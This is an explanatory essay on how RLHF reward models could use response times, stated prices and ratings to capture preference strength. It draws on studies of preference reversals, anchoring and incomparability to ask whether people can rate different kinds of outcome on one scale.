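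ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, avoids comparing times across such groups.

1. The developer sorts comparisons into strata, groups within which speed should mean roughly the same thing. A stratum might hold one annotator's choices on texts of similar length.
2. Within each stratum, the developer ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest and discards the times themselves.
3. At the bottom of each ranking the developer adds an artificial item, the anchor, with a fixed score of zero.
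4. The reward model trains to reproduce the rankings, where each comparison's score is the preferred response's lead over the rejected one.

The loss comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to whole rankings. The probability that a comparison with lead *s* comes first is e^*s* divided by the sum of the same quantity for everything in the ranking. The model repeats this calculation with the remaining items for second place, then for each later place.

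Suppose a stratum has two comparisons. If the reward model gives the faster one a lead of 2 and the slower one a lead of 1, the observed ranking has a probability of

e² / (e² + e + 1) × e / (e + 1) = 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49.

If the model swaps the two leads, the probability falls to 0.22, so training favors larger leads for faster choices. Without the anchor, adding the same number to both leads would leave the probability unchanged, so the leads would have no fixed zero and could be negative. The anchor makes training favor positive leads, so the model also learns which response won. A stratum with only one comparison gives exactly the Bradley-Terry loss.

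This assumes only that faster choices mean stronger preferences within a stratum, and it needs no formula linking seconds to value. The assumption can still fail, because an annotator who skims two long answers and misses an error may also choose quickly, and her speed would then count as evidence of a strong preference.

### Does ResponseRank recover distances?

Kaufmann and colleagues introduce a metric for distance that ignores whether the order is right. It is the correlation, across many pairs of items, between the absolute difference in true value and the absolute difference in predicted reward. A score of 1 means the predicted distances are right up to a choice of unit, and 0 means they are uncorrelated with the true distances.

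If three items are worth 0, 1 and 2, and a model scores them 0, 1 and 8, the ranking is perfect, but the correlation between true and predicted distances over the three pairs is only 0.61. A model that reversed every preference could still have a correlation of 1, so the researchers also report ordinary accuracy. The metric requires the true values, which are available only in simulations.

The synthetic tests used items with known values and simulated choices and response times. The researchers multiplied the times in each stratum by a random factor to imitate fast and slow annotators. ResponseRank matched the performance of Bradley-Terry with 61% to 83% as much data, and its advantage was largest when the times contained no noise. Randomly shuffling the times made performance notably worse, which confirms that the method was using them. A rival method that converted times to distances with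 a fixed formula did worse than ignoring the times, because the formula did not adjust for differences between strata.

Only one of the tests used real human response times, from a dataset called MultiPref, and they performed poorly. MultiPref has 227 annotators and four judgements of each pair of chatbot answers. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the response times were less informative because annotators also had to grade the strength of their preference, judge several qualities separately and justify their answers. That is plausible, but the method still has no successful test on human response times.

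When the researchers ranked comparisons from the same dataset by how many of the four annotators agreed, accuracy on a separate benchmark rose by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry, and the model matched Bradley-Terry's accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs. When they used the annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference, accuracy rose by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

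But the successful version relies on agreement, which is a choice frequency, so it has the same weakness as Bradley-Terry. Some of the improvement may also be unrelated to preference strength. On MultiPref's own test set, even random rankings beat the main Bradley-Terry model. The researchers attribute this to the ranking loss reducing overfitting as a side effect.

The final experiments trained agents on four simulated control tasks, three in which a body moves and one in which a car merges onto a highway. The signal of preference strength was the true difference in score between two attempts, which no annotator would know. ResponseRank generally produced more accurate reward models and better agents, but each setup had only five runs and the differences were often within the margin of error.

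### Two prompts and one missing number

Prices are the most direct of the three kinds of evidence because the annotator states the size of the improvement herself. Whitfill and Slocum use an impossibility theorem to argue that developers need this kind of evidence.

Two developers can agree about which response is better on each prompt and still prefer different models. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts, and model 1 gives the better response to the first while model 2 gives the better response to the second. One developer values the improvement at 5 on the first prompt and 1 on the second, so she prefers model 1, while the other values them at 1 and 5, so he prefers model 2.

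Both developers would give identical labels to every comparison. An algorithm given only the labels must therefore choose the same model for both, however many labels it has, so one developer gets the wrong model.

The theorem assumes that ordinal labels are free of error. If people make mistakes in the way Bradley-Terry describes, the two developers' labels would differ. The first developer would pick the better response 99% of the time on the first prompt and 73% on the second, and the other developer would do the reverse. With enough repeats, an algorithm could tell them apart. The argument therefore depends on Whitfill and Slocum's separate objections to Bradley-Terry. Xing's result about attention also partly addresses this problem, because if attention can vary freely between comparisons, even exact choice frequencies could have come from either developer.

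Prices supply the missing number. Whitfill and Slocum train the reward model to minimize

(*r*(*x*, *y*′) − *r*(*x*, *y*) − *w*)²,

where *w* is what the annotator would pay to replace response *y* with *y*′. They prove that with accurate prices for every pair, maximizing this reward selects the best available model. They also give a version that trains the language model directly, as DPO does.

Unlike in Bradley-Terry, random errors here don't change the unit, and a unanimous preference gets a finite gap. If a hundred people price the same improvement and their answers average $2, the best-fitting gap is 2, whether they nearly agree or differ widely. Random errors make that average less certain.

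### Five annotators, 25,000 prices

To test this, Whitfill and Slocum built a dataset called CardinalPrefs. Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, priced over 25,000 pairs of chatbot responses. They were asked for the most they would be happy to spend to get the better response. For some of the data, annotators instead compared each improvement with a reference improvement worth 1. The annotators reported that choosing a response and adding a price took 6% to 10% longer than choosing alone.

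Each training example has one price from one person. On a small separate set, annotators agreed with each other about 67% of the time. They earned about $15 an hour plus a bonus for agreement, which may have encouraged them to guess what the others would say.

Whitfill and Slocum show one randomly drawn example each of a high and a low price. The high price, 6.34, was for a full answer to a question about data structures. The rejected response was only "#NAME?", an error message that spreadsheets show when they can't read a formula. The price was reasonable, but the error probably came from data handling rather than a chatbot. The low price, 0.13, was for a slightly more formal and informative explanation of the term "nuclear family".

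They also divide each annotator's prices by their standard deviation and plot the results, which have a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve. They take this as evidence against Bradley-Terry, but the plot doesn't test that model, because its assumption is about the noise in repeated judgements of one pair, not how gaps are distributed across different pairs.

A better check is how well models predict prices for new pairs. A model trained on prices had 56% lower squared error than one trained on choices. The prices therefore contain a pattern that a model can learn, although training on prices should give a model an advantage at predicting them.

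### Adding up prices against counting wins

The most informative experiment used two models that differed on only three prompts, so that an annotator could judge each model as a whole. For each set of three prompts, she chose the better response to each prompt, priced each improvement, and said which model she preferred overall. The training methods could only shift weight from one model to the other. Here, DPO amounts to a majority vote over the three prompts, and the price method adds up the prices of the improvements in each model's favor and compares the totals.

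The price method favored the model that the annotator preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, of which the price method was right in 44 and DPO in 16. These add up to more than 48 because both methods counted as right when the annotator was indifferent, which must have happened in 12 cases. In the other 36, the price method was right 32 times and DPO 4 times.

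The theorem is about these cases, in which one large improvement outweighs two small ones. The result is good evidence that people's prices for parts match their judgements of wholes. But the same annotators gave both, so the result shows that they were consistent, not that they would pay those amounts. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after seeing promising results, so the size of the difference may be somewhat inflated.

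### Training on exact and human distances

In a second experiment, a reward model replaced people and supplied the true distance for every pair. The price method was trained on these distances, while DPO was trained only on which response was better. The price method improved average true reward by about 50% more than DPO did, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000.

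The simulation shows how valuable perfect distances would be, but not whether people can supply them. It also puts Bradley-Terry at a disadvantage, because the simulated choices contained no mistakes and so carried no information about distance. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that cardinal labels would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many. That follows only if the prices people give are nearly as accurate as the simulated ones.

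The third experiment used the real prices to train a 7-billion-parameter language model. The first four rows of the table show how often each trained model favored the response that annotators preferred.

| Measure | DPO | Price method |
|---|---|---|
| All new pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
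| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The results match Whitfill and Slocum's prediction. The price method was no better on pairs overall, but it did better on pairs with high prices and worse on pairs that differed in style. An AI model classified the differences as substance or style. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares answers with those of a stronger model, the price method won two more comparisons in every hundred, a relative increase of about 55%. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the methods scored within half a point of each other.

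The differences are small, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error. Both models were barely better than chance on all pairs. The results depended heavily on how strongly training penalized changes to the original model. With a weaker penalty, the price method reached 65.0% on all pairs and DPO 50.0%. With a stronger penalty, both fell to 34.0%, well below chance. The price method was ahead on price-weighted pairs at all three penalty strengths, so the direction of the effect looks more reliable than its size.

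### Money that nobody pays

No annotator in CardinalPrefs gave up any money. Economists call the difference between what people say they would pay and what they do pay "hypothetical bias". Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge that real payments would be better but say they would be difficult to arrange for language models. They add that experimental economists often find no major difference between stated and actual payments, and cite a 2005 meta-analysis by James Murphy and colleagues, which found that the median stated value was about 1.35 times the actual one, with some much larger ratios. A 2020 meta-analysis by Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt, which they also cite, put the average overstatement at about 21%.

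Overstated prices can mislead training if the overstatement varies with the kind of improvement. If people overstated every price by the same proportion, only the unit would change, and training would select the same model. But suppose a medical correction is worth $3 to an annotator and two style improvements are worth $2 each, so the style improvements are worth more together. If she doubles her stated price for the medical correction, perhaps because a low price for safety would look callous, the stated prices are $6 for the correction and $4 for the two style improvements, and training wrongly favors the correction.

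Annotators also had to price answers they had no use for, because the prompts were other people's. A person who doesn't need to know about data structures might reasonably pay nothing for a good explanation, so she has to imagine being someone who does. Whitfill and Slocum's preferred interpretation adds another step, because they want the reward to represent the developer's preferences, not the annotator's.

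Even if people state their prices honestly, those prices may not be proportional to value. Whitfill and Slocum assume that every dollar is worth the same, which is reasonable for sums that are small compared with a person's wealth, but less so for the price of an error that could kill someone. A fixed budget also limits the highest price a person can give, much as the top grade limits a rating.

### Insensitivity to quantity

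The prices people state can also vary too little with the quantity of a good. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Stated sums can also be erratic, as jurors' damage awards are.

If annotators would pay about the same to remove one wrong dose from an answer as to remove ten, their prices do not measure the size of the improvement, and collecting more prices would not help. This would harm a reward scale more than a uniform overstatement would.

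Whitfill and Slocum do not discuss this problem, but parts of their design may reduce it. Each person in the bird survey saw only one number, whereas the CardinalPrefs annotators priced many improvements and could compare them. The experiment with three prompts is also somewhat reassuring, because prices unrelated to the size of the improvements would not have predicted overall preferences so much better than a majority vote did. But that experiment tests only which side has the larger total, so the prices could still be too low for large improvements.

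A more direct test would be to ask an annotator to price the move between each pair of three responses. Suppose she would pay $2 to move from a poor answer to a fair one and $3 to move from the fair answer to a good one. If her prices are distances, she should pay $5 to move from the poor answer directly to the good one. If she offers only $3, no set of rewards matches all three prices, and the squared-error fit gives gaps of $1.33 and $2.33. With only one price per prompt, the fit would be perfect and the inconsistency would go undetected.

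## Can people rate different kinds of outcome on one scale?

If an annotator's prices add up across three answers to one question, that would show she has a consistent scale for those answers, but she might still use a different scale for everything else. Suppose she gives a chatbot's poem and its medical advice 7 out of 10 each. She may mean only that each is good compared with other chatbot answers of its kind. In that case, the two may not be equally valuable, and a point gained on one may not make up for a point lost on the other. But training that maximizes average reward treats those points as interchangeable.

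### An expensive scarf and a cheap coat

*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment in which students imagined receiving a graduation gift and judged how generous the giver was. Half read about a $45 scarf from a store where scarves cost $5 to $50. The rest read about a $55 coat from a store where coats cost $50 to $500. The students who read about the scarf judged the giver to be more generous than the other group did, although the coat cost more.

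People judge social problems in a similar way. They considered cyanide fishing in Asian coral reefs more important than multiple myeloma (a cancer) among the elderly when they saw one problem at a time, but less important when they saw both together. Hsee and colleagues explain this with norm theory, the idea that people judge a thing against what is typical of its category. Myeloma seems minor for a human disease, while cyanide fishing seems serious for an ecological problem.

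The comparison class also affects the size of the gaps between ratings. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate a university applicant's potential from 0 to 10, given her score on an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw one score. Some knew nothing about other people's scores, some knew the average was 1,250, and some knew scores ranged from 1,100 to 1,400.

| What students knew | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
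|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The range | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students' ratings of the lowest and highest exam scores differed by 0.71 points when they knew neither the range nor the average, and by 5.26 points when they knew the range. Among students who knew only the average, ratings differed by 1.69 points between two scores on either side of it but by 0.15 between two scores just below it, though both pairs were 100 exam points apart. An annotator who has read hundreds of chatbot poems but little medical advice may likewise spread her poetry ratings widely and bunch her medical ratings near the middle. A reward model trained on those ratings would then give more weight to differences between poems than to differences between medical answers.

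### Side by side or one at a time

Which of two options people value more can also depend on whether they see them together or separately. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996), 112 students imagined hiring a programmer to work in a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered the experienced one $33,200 a year on average and the other $31,200. Among students who saw only one candidate, those who saw the experienced one offered $26,800 on average, and those who saw the one with better grades offered $32,700.

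Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. The students knew what a grade average of 4.9 meant, but few knew whether 70 programs was a lot until they saw someone with 10. He tested this with two CD players, one with clearer sound and one that held more discs. He gave sound quality as an obscure percentage and told some of the 202 participants the range for most players on the market. The table shows how much more people would pay for the first option in each pair than for the second.

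| First option over second | Seen together | Seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced programmer over one with better grades | $2,000 | −$5,900 |
| Clearer CD player over larger one, range unknown | $24 | −$44 |
| Clearer CD player over larger one, range known | $36 | $45 |

The reversal disappeared when people knew the range. In the hiring study, the $2,000 lead was not statistically significant by itself, but the change between the two settings was.

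RLHF mixes these two settings. Annotators usually see two responses to one prompt side by side, but they rarely see a poem beside medical advice. They can therefore notice that one answer covers twice as many side effects as the other, but any comparison of poems with medical advice has to come from separate ratings. Telling annotators the range of quality for each kind of task might help them use the rating scale more evenly. It would also encourage them to rate each response relative to that range, so a 7 for a poem would still not be worth the same as a 7 for medical advice.

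People who rate things separately can even mark something down for an addition that makes it better. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. When people saw both sets, they valued the larger one more. An annotator might likewise mark down a long answer for two clumsy sentences, even though it contains everything useful in a shorter answer and more. Side-by-side judgement is clearly better in that case, but not always, because users normally read one answer at a time and may not care about a difference that shows only in comparison.

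### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

How people express a preference also matters. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) paired bets with nearly equal expected values. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair and, about an hour later, named the lowest price they would sell each bet for.

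The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they asked a higher price for the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they asked a higher price for the safe bet only 6% of the time. They weren't indifferent between the bets, either. They rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and their average rating was 3.10 for the safe-bet choices they later contradicted and 3.06 for those they didn't.

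Random error alone can't produce this pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic assumed that people truly preferred the safe bet with probability *p*, and that their choices and prices each differed from their true preference at some fixed error rate. The first experiment's results would then require *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.295. But *p*(1 − *p*) is at most 0.25, reached when *p* is one half, so no value of *p* fits the results.

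People seem to weigh the features of a bet differently when choosing between bets than when pricing them. In the second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, people chose the safe bet more often when the long shot carried a larger possible loss (a correlation of 0.82), but the loss had no such effect on prices. The ratio of the two possible winnings correlated with how many people priced the long shot higher (0.55), but not with choices (−0.03). Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it too little for the odds.

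Higher stakes and more care reduced the effect but did not remove it. In the third experiment, 14 students made every choice and named every price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and then played the bets for money. They still priced the long shot higher in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among gamblers in a casino (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

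The effect may be smaller for chatbot answers, because they contain no dollar amount for people to start from. People may also correct themselves when someone points out the conflict. The experimenter challenged 11 students. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after he explained how he could repeatedly trade bets with them at a profit. The other two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

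### Arbitrary levels, orderly differences

The prices a person would pay for different products can be consistent with each other even when their overall level is arbitrary. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for the dollar amount given by the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing that they might have to buy one. Students with numbers in the top fifth would pay $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth would pay $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball.

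In another experiment, 132 people listened to an unpleasant noise and said how much money they would need to hear it again. Before naming a price, some answered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. The first group asked for 40 cents on average and the second for 60. Both groups asked for more when the noise was longer, and the ratios between prices for different lengths were about the same in both groups. Economists who repeated the experiment in 2014 found that the initial question had a weaker effect, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

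If the level is arbitrary but the ratios are stable, an annotator could value one kind of improvement consistently while the rate at which she trades it for another kind depends on where she happened to start. Ariely and colleagues tested such a rate in an experiment without money. They had 59 people taste a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar and hear the noise. They asked half of them whether they would rather have a medium-sized drink or one minute of the noise, and asked the rest the same question about three minutes. Everyone then chose between drinks of three sizes and noises of various lengths. On average, the first group would endure up to 82 seconds of noise to avoid a drink and the second group up to 162 seconds, so the initial question roughly doubled the rate at which people traded one unpleasant experience for the other. Both groups would endure more noise to avoid a larger drink.

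Two other results suggest that how people rank different kinds of outcome is more stable. In one experiment, the anchor changed the price people put on the noise but did not detectably change where they ranked it among annoyances such as missing a bus or having a blood test. In another, the anchor had no significant effect on whether people preferred the noise to having a finger squeezed in a vise, but that experiment had only 44 participants and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

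Agreement between annotators would not prove that their common level is meaningful. When Ariely and colleagues had groups of six to eight people bid against each other for payments to hear the noise, bids converged within each group over nine rounds, but the groups that had started from 10 cents did not converge with those that had started from $1. Annotators who train together on the same examples could likewise settle on an exchange rate between tone and accuracy that a group trained on different examples would not share.

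### Shared outrage, erratic awards

Juries in the United States must turn a moral judgement into a sum of money when they award punitive damages. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) asked 899 people eligible for jury service to judge personal-injury cases (the number comes from *Assessing Punitive Damages*, a less technical account of the same study by Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997). Participants rated how outrageous the defendant's conduct was and how severe the punishment should be, and proposed awards in dollars.

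Sunstein and colleagues found that people's moral judgements, rated on a scale from 0 to 6, were similar across race, sex, age, wealth and education, but their dollar awards varied erratically. They conclude that people share moral judgements but have trouble converting them to a scale with no upper limit. *Punitive Damages*, a later work on experiments with more than 600 mock juries, gives a real example. Two Alabama juries heard identical cases against BMW, and one awarded $4 million in punitive damages while the other awarded none.

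The contrast is less complete than it looks, partly because a seven-point scale leaves little room for wild disagreement. Participants agreed more on how to rank the cases than on how to rate them, and they tended to place a case near the middle of the scale when they saw it alone. All the cases involved one area of law, so the agreement doesn't show that people could rate a faulty product and a case of discrimination on one scale. Exxon, which had an interest in limits on punitive damages, paid for the study.

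The result also depends on whether a developer averages dollar amounts or their logarithms. Sunstein and colleagues accept that the logarithms of real awards are fairly predictable, but reply that defendants pay in dollars. Suppose three jurors propose $100,000, $1 million and $10 million. These amounts are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so averaging their logarithms gives $1 million. The dollar average is $3.7 million, and one juror accounts for 90% of it. A developer averaging prices for chatbot answers would have to choose between these calculations, and the agreement among the jurors' moral ratings wouldn't show which to use.

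### Matching brightness to loudness

The best evidence that people can compare different kinds of things comes from perception. Stevens studied a task called cross-modality matching, in which a person sees a light and turns a dial until a tone seems as loud as the light is bright. People's matches are quite regular.

Stevens held that the strength of a sensation grows as a power of physical intensity. If brightness is *aLᵐ* for a light of intensity *L*, and loudness is *bSⁿ* for a sound of intensity *S*, then setting them equal gives

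log *S* = (*m*/*n*) log *L* + constant.

On a logarithmic plot, the matches should therefore lie on a straight line with slope *m*/*n*. Researchers can estimate *m* and *n* separately by asking people to assign numbers to lights and to sounds. Both are about 0.3 when intensity means energy, so if the light becomes ten times as intense, the matching sound should become about ten times as intense. Matches made without any numbers were close to this prediction, which is strong evidence that people weren't simply making up numbers in the separate tasks.

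The matches don't determine the distances between sensations, though. If brightness and loudness were both the squares of what Stevens supposed, people would make the same matches, but the gaps between sensations would be different. People can also match two things in intensity without valuing them equally. Someone might judge a light and a noise equally intense and pay a dollar to stop the noise but nothing to dim the light. Likewise, an annotator could learn to match the rudeness of one answer to the inaccuracy of another, and might do it consistently by comparing "very rude" with "very inaccurate". Her matches wouldn't show how much rudeness she would accept to remove an error.

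In Stevens's work, when people choose their own numbers for loudness without a reference tone, the numbers vary greatly between people but the ratios are fairly stable. Ariely and colleagues report that Kahneman and others saw the same pattern in stated prices. They add that it is more surprising for prices, because people should know what a dollar is worth in other small pleasures, whereas nobody knows beforehand what 100 points of loudness means. In this respect, points on a rating form are more like points of loudness than dollars.

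### Adding helpfulness to harmlessness

Developers who care about several qualities can collect a separate rating for each one, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, accuracy and style. To train a model on average reward, they must then combine the ratings into one number. The simplest method is a weighted sum:

*R* = *w*₁ · helpfulness + *w*₂ · harmlessness.

The ratio *w*₂/*w*₁ is an exchange rate, the number of helpfulness points that make up for losing one point of harmlessness. Suppose answer A scores 9 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness, and answer B scores 6 and 7. With equal weights, A wins by 14 to 13. If the developer doubles every harmlessness rating, perhaps because the form runs from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 10, B wins by 20 to 19 with the same weights, even though neither answer's rank on either quality has changed. B wins whenever one point on the original harmlessness scale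 is worth more than 1.5 helpfulness points.

Dividing each rating by its standard deviation makes the exchange rate depend on the data, so it isn't a neutral solution. If helpfulness ratings have a standard deviation of 3 and harmlessness ratings a standard deviation of 1, B wins by 9 to 8. If the developer adds many dangerous prompts and the standard deviation of harmlessness also rises to 3, A wins again, only because the added prompts reduced the weight given to harmlessness.

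Another option is to transform each score before adding, using a function such as log σ(*r* − *t*), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model and *t* is a threshold for an acceptable score. An extra point raises the transformed score by almost nothing far above the threshold and by nearly a full point far below it. Suppose A's scores are 3 above the threshold for helpfulness and 1 below it for harmlessness, and B's are 0.5 above both. Measured from the threshold, the plain sums are 2 for A and 1 for B, so A ranks higher. After the transformation, the totals are −1.36 for A and −0.95 for B, so B ranks higher.

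This is sensible if a dangerous answer shouldn't win by being very helpful. However, the result now depends on where the developer sets the threshold. Adding a constant to every harmlessness score doesn't change which answer wins under a weighted sum, but it can when the threshold is fixed. Pairwise labels don't determine this constant, and people may not have a reliable zero of their own. In Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, some people could not tell whether an experience was good or bad even after sampling it.

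Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2, one for helpfulness and one for safety. When a prompt was risky or the safety score fell below a cutoff, it used only the safety score instead of trading the two off at a fixed rate. Below the cutoff, no amount of helpfulness could compensate for a lower safety score, though Meta still had to choose the cutoff.

### Do overall judgements imply stable weights?

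Developers can also learn the weights from overall choices. They collect separate ratings for each response, ask annotators which response is better overall, and find the weights that best predict the choices:

log-odds of choosing A = *w*₁ · (A's lead in helpfulness) + *w*₂ · (A's lead in harmlessness).

This replaces the developer's guess with evidence about people, but the learned weights apply in other settings only if people use the same weights there. Hsee's study of programmers suggests that they often don't. Suppose a point of grade average was worth $4,000 to the students in both settings. The candidates differed by 1.9 points and 60 programs, so each program would be worth about $160 when students saw both candidates and $28 when they saw only one. Weights learned from separate ratings would value experience at less than a fifth of what the comparison implies.

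How a question is asked can change how much weight people give each attribute, even when they see both options together. Hsee and colleagues describe a 1988 experiment by Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic about two engineers. One scored 86 for technical skill and 76 for human relations, and the other scored 78 and 91. Most people chose the first engineer, giving 8 points of technical skill more weight than 15 points of human relations. Other participants saw the same table with one number missing and filled it in to make the candidates equally attractive. Their answers typically implied that they would have preferred the second engineer. People seem to give more weight to the most important attribute when they choose between options than when they fill in a number to make the options equal.

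The same effect may appear in language models. Whitfill and Slocum's choice-trained model did better on style and their price-trained model did slightly better on substance, as if the annotators had weighed the two differently depending on the question. But the training methods differed too, so this is weak evidence. A stronger test would estimate the weights from half of the trade-offs and check whether they predict the rest, then repeat the estimate with ratings, prices and direct choices.

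### Testing an exchange rate

Suppose an annotator judges one wrong date in an answer to be as bad as three rude sentences, and three rude sentences to be as bad as six typos. If she has a common scale, she should judge the wrong date to be as bad as the six typos when she compares them directly. She should also pay about the same to remove the wrong date, all three rude sentences, or all six typos. This test uses fixed bundles of flaws, so it doesn't assume that the sixth typo is as annoying as the first.

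Passing this test once would not be enough. Ariely and colleagues' participants gave consistent answers after starting from an arbitrary number, and an annotator who remembers her first answer can make the later ones agree with it. A researcher would need to start different annotators from different numbers, then ask the same annotators again some weeks later with a different starting number. She should also vary what they see beside each answer, since the salaries the students set for programmers depended on whether they saw a rival candidate. If annotators still rate the wrong date as about as bad as six typos, the exchange rate probably reflects something they value.

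The methods can be useful even if they don't agree exactly. To choose between answers A and B in the example, the developer only needs to know whether a point of harmlessness is worth more than 1.5 points of helpfulness. If direct choices give a rate of 2, prices give 3 and a chain of comparisons gives 5, the annotators have no precise common scale, but B is better at all three rates. If the methods give 1, 1.5 and 2, the better answer depends on which method the developer uses.

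## What if two outcomes have no common measure?

If an annotator's exchange rate between helpfulness and harmlessness comes out at 1, 1.5 or 2 depending on the question, she may have a precise rate that the questions measure badly, or she may have no precise rate. Suppose a man newly diagnosed with diabetes asks a chatbot what to expect. Answer A explains the treatment in detail, and answer B is shorter and kinder. An annotator who reads both carefully might find neither better, yet hesitate to call them equal.

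### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers have an argument that such answers really aren't equal. Let A+ be answer A with one more useful sentence about side effects. The annotator judges that:

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ is better than A but not better than B, so A and B are not equally good. Neither is better than the other, so none of the three usual relations (better, worse, equally good) holds between them. We call such a pair "unranked", whatever the explanation.

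The philosopher Ruth Chang makes the argument with desserts in *Hard Choices* (2017). You taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Whipped cream improves the pie, but it still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. If one dollop makes too little difference to notice, you can add a second and some cinnamon. All the judgements must concern the same thing, here tastiness, or the improvement might be irrelevant to the comparison. Chang traces the argument to Ronald de Sousa in 1974, and notes that Leonard Savage had used related premises in 1954 to tell preference from indifference.

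No set of reward scores can match all three judgements. Two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so A and B must get the same score if neither is better. A+ scores higher than A, so it must also score higher than B.

### Incomparability, parity, vagueness or ignorance?

Incommensurable outcomes lack a common unit, but some can still be compared. Chang calls outcomes "incomparable" only if no relation of value holds between them. For example, a lifetime achievement adds more to a person's life than an apple pie does, even if nobody can say how many times more.

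Joseph Raz took the small-improvement argument to show that some options are incomparable. Chang objects that people use reasons to choose between careers or places to live, which they could not do if the options were incomparable. She proposes a fourth relation, parity. Two options are on a par if they are very different in kind but in the same neighborhood of overall value, like two essays that earn a B for different strengths. The difference between them has a size but favors neither. A difference between two reward scores can't represent this, because it always favors one option unless it is zero.

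Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, also argued that such options must be comparable. She starts with a version of A so bad that B is clearly better, then improves it in tiny steps, each in a single respect, until it becomes A. If no tiny step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, A and B are comparable. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that this argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". The same reasoning would show that removing grains one at a time never destroys a heap of sand. *Parity and Comparability* adds that the premise about tiny steps may assume what Chang needs to prove. Boot agrees with Raz that the small-improvement argument supports incomparability rather than a fourth relation.

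John Broome's explanation is that "better than" is vague. Just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, it may be indeterminate whether A is better than B. He argues that this leaves no room for definite incomparability. Suppose A and B were definitely incomparable, and we kept improving A. We would reach a vague zone where it was false that B was better, but neither true nor false that the improved A was better. Broome thinks that the improved A would then have more to be said for it and so would be better, which means the zone could not be vague. Other philosophers have offered counterexamples to the inference that the improved A would be better. *The small improvement argument*, a 2008 paper, argues only that the argument in its title cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness.

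The remaining possibility is that one answer is slightly better, or they are exactly equal, and the annotator can't tell. Chang replies that you have authority over what tastes better to you, so there is no further fact you could be missing. She adds that people can be practically certain that two options are unranked, much as they can be practically certain that they turned off the kitchen lights. The reply about taste is convincing for desserts but weaker for annotators, who can easily be wrong about whether an answer is accurate and useful to somebody else.

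Messerli and Reuter ran the first experiments on hard comparisons. A significant majority of people violated transitivity. For example, a person violates transitivity if they call A and B equal and prefer A+, an improved version of A, to A, but don't prefer A+ to B. In some of these cases, people did not regard the options as incomparable, and Messerli and Reuter think this fits parity or rough equality better than incomparability.

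For a reward model, the important division is between ignorance and the other three explanations. If the annotator just doesn't know which answer is better, a correct pair of scores exists and better evidence might reveal it. If the answers are incomparable, on a par or vaguely ranked, no single pair of scores is correct.

### A set of utility functions

Instead of one utility function, a developer can use a set of them and rank one answer above another only when every function in the set agrees. Suppose the annotator cares about information and kindness, and values an answer at

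*u*(answer) = *w* · information + (1 − *w*) · kindness.

She thinks any *w* from 0.3 to 0.5 is reasonable, and her values give her no reason to prefer one weight in that range over another. Each answer's value changes linearly with *w*, so checking both ends of the range is enough.

| Answer | Information | Kindness | Value at *w* = 0.3 | Value at *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
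| A with 1 point more information | 6 | 5 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| A with 2 points more information | 7 | 5 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

B beats A at one end of the range of weights and loses at the other, so they are unranked. One extra point of information improves A at every weight, but B still beats it at a weight of 0.3, so the two remain unranked. These are the three judgements in the small-improvement argument. With two extra points, A beats B at every weight.

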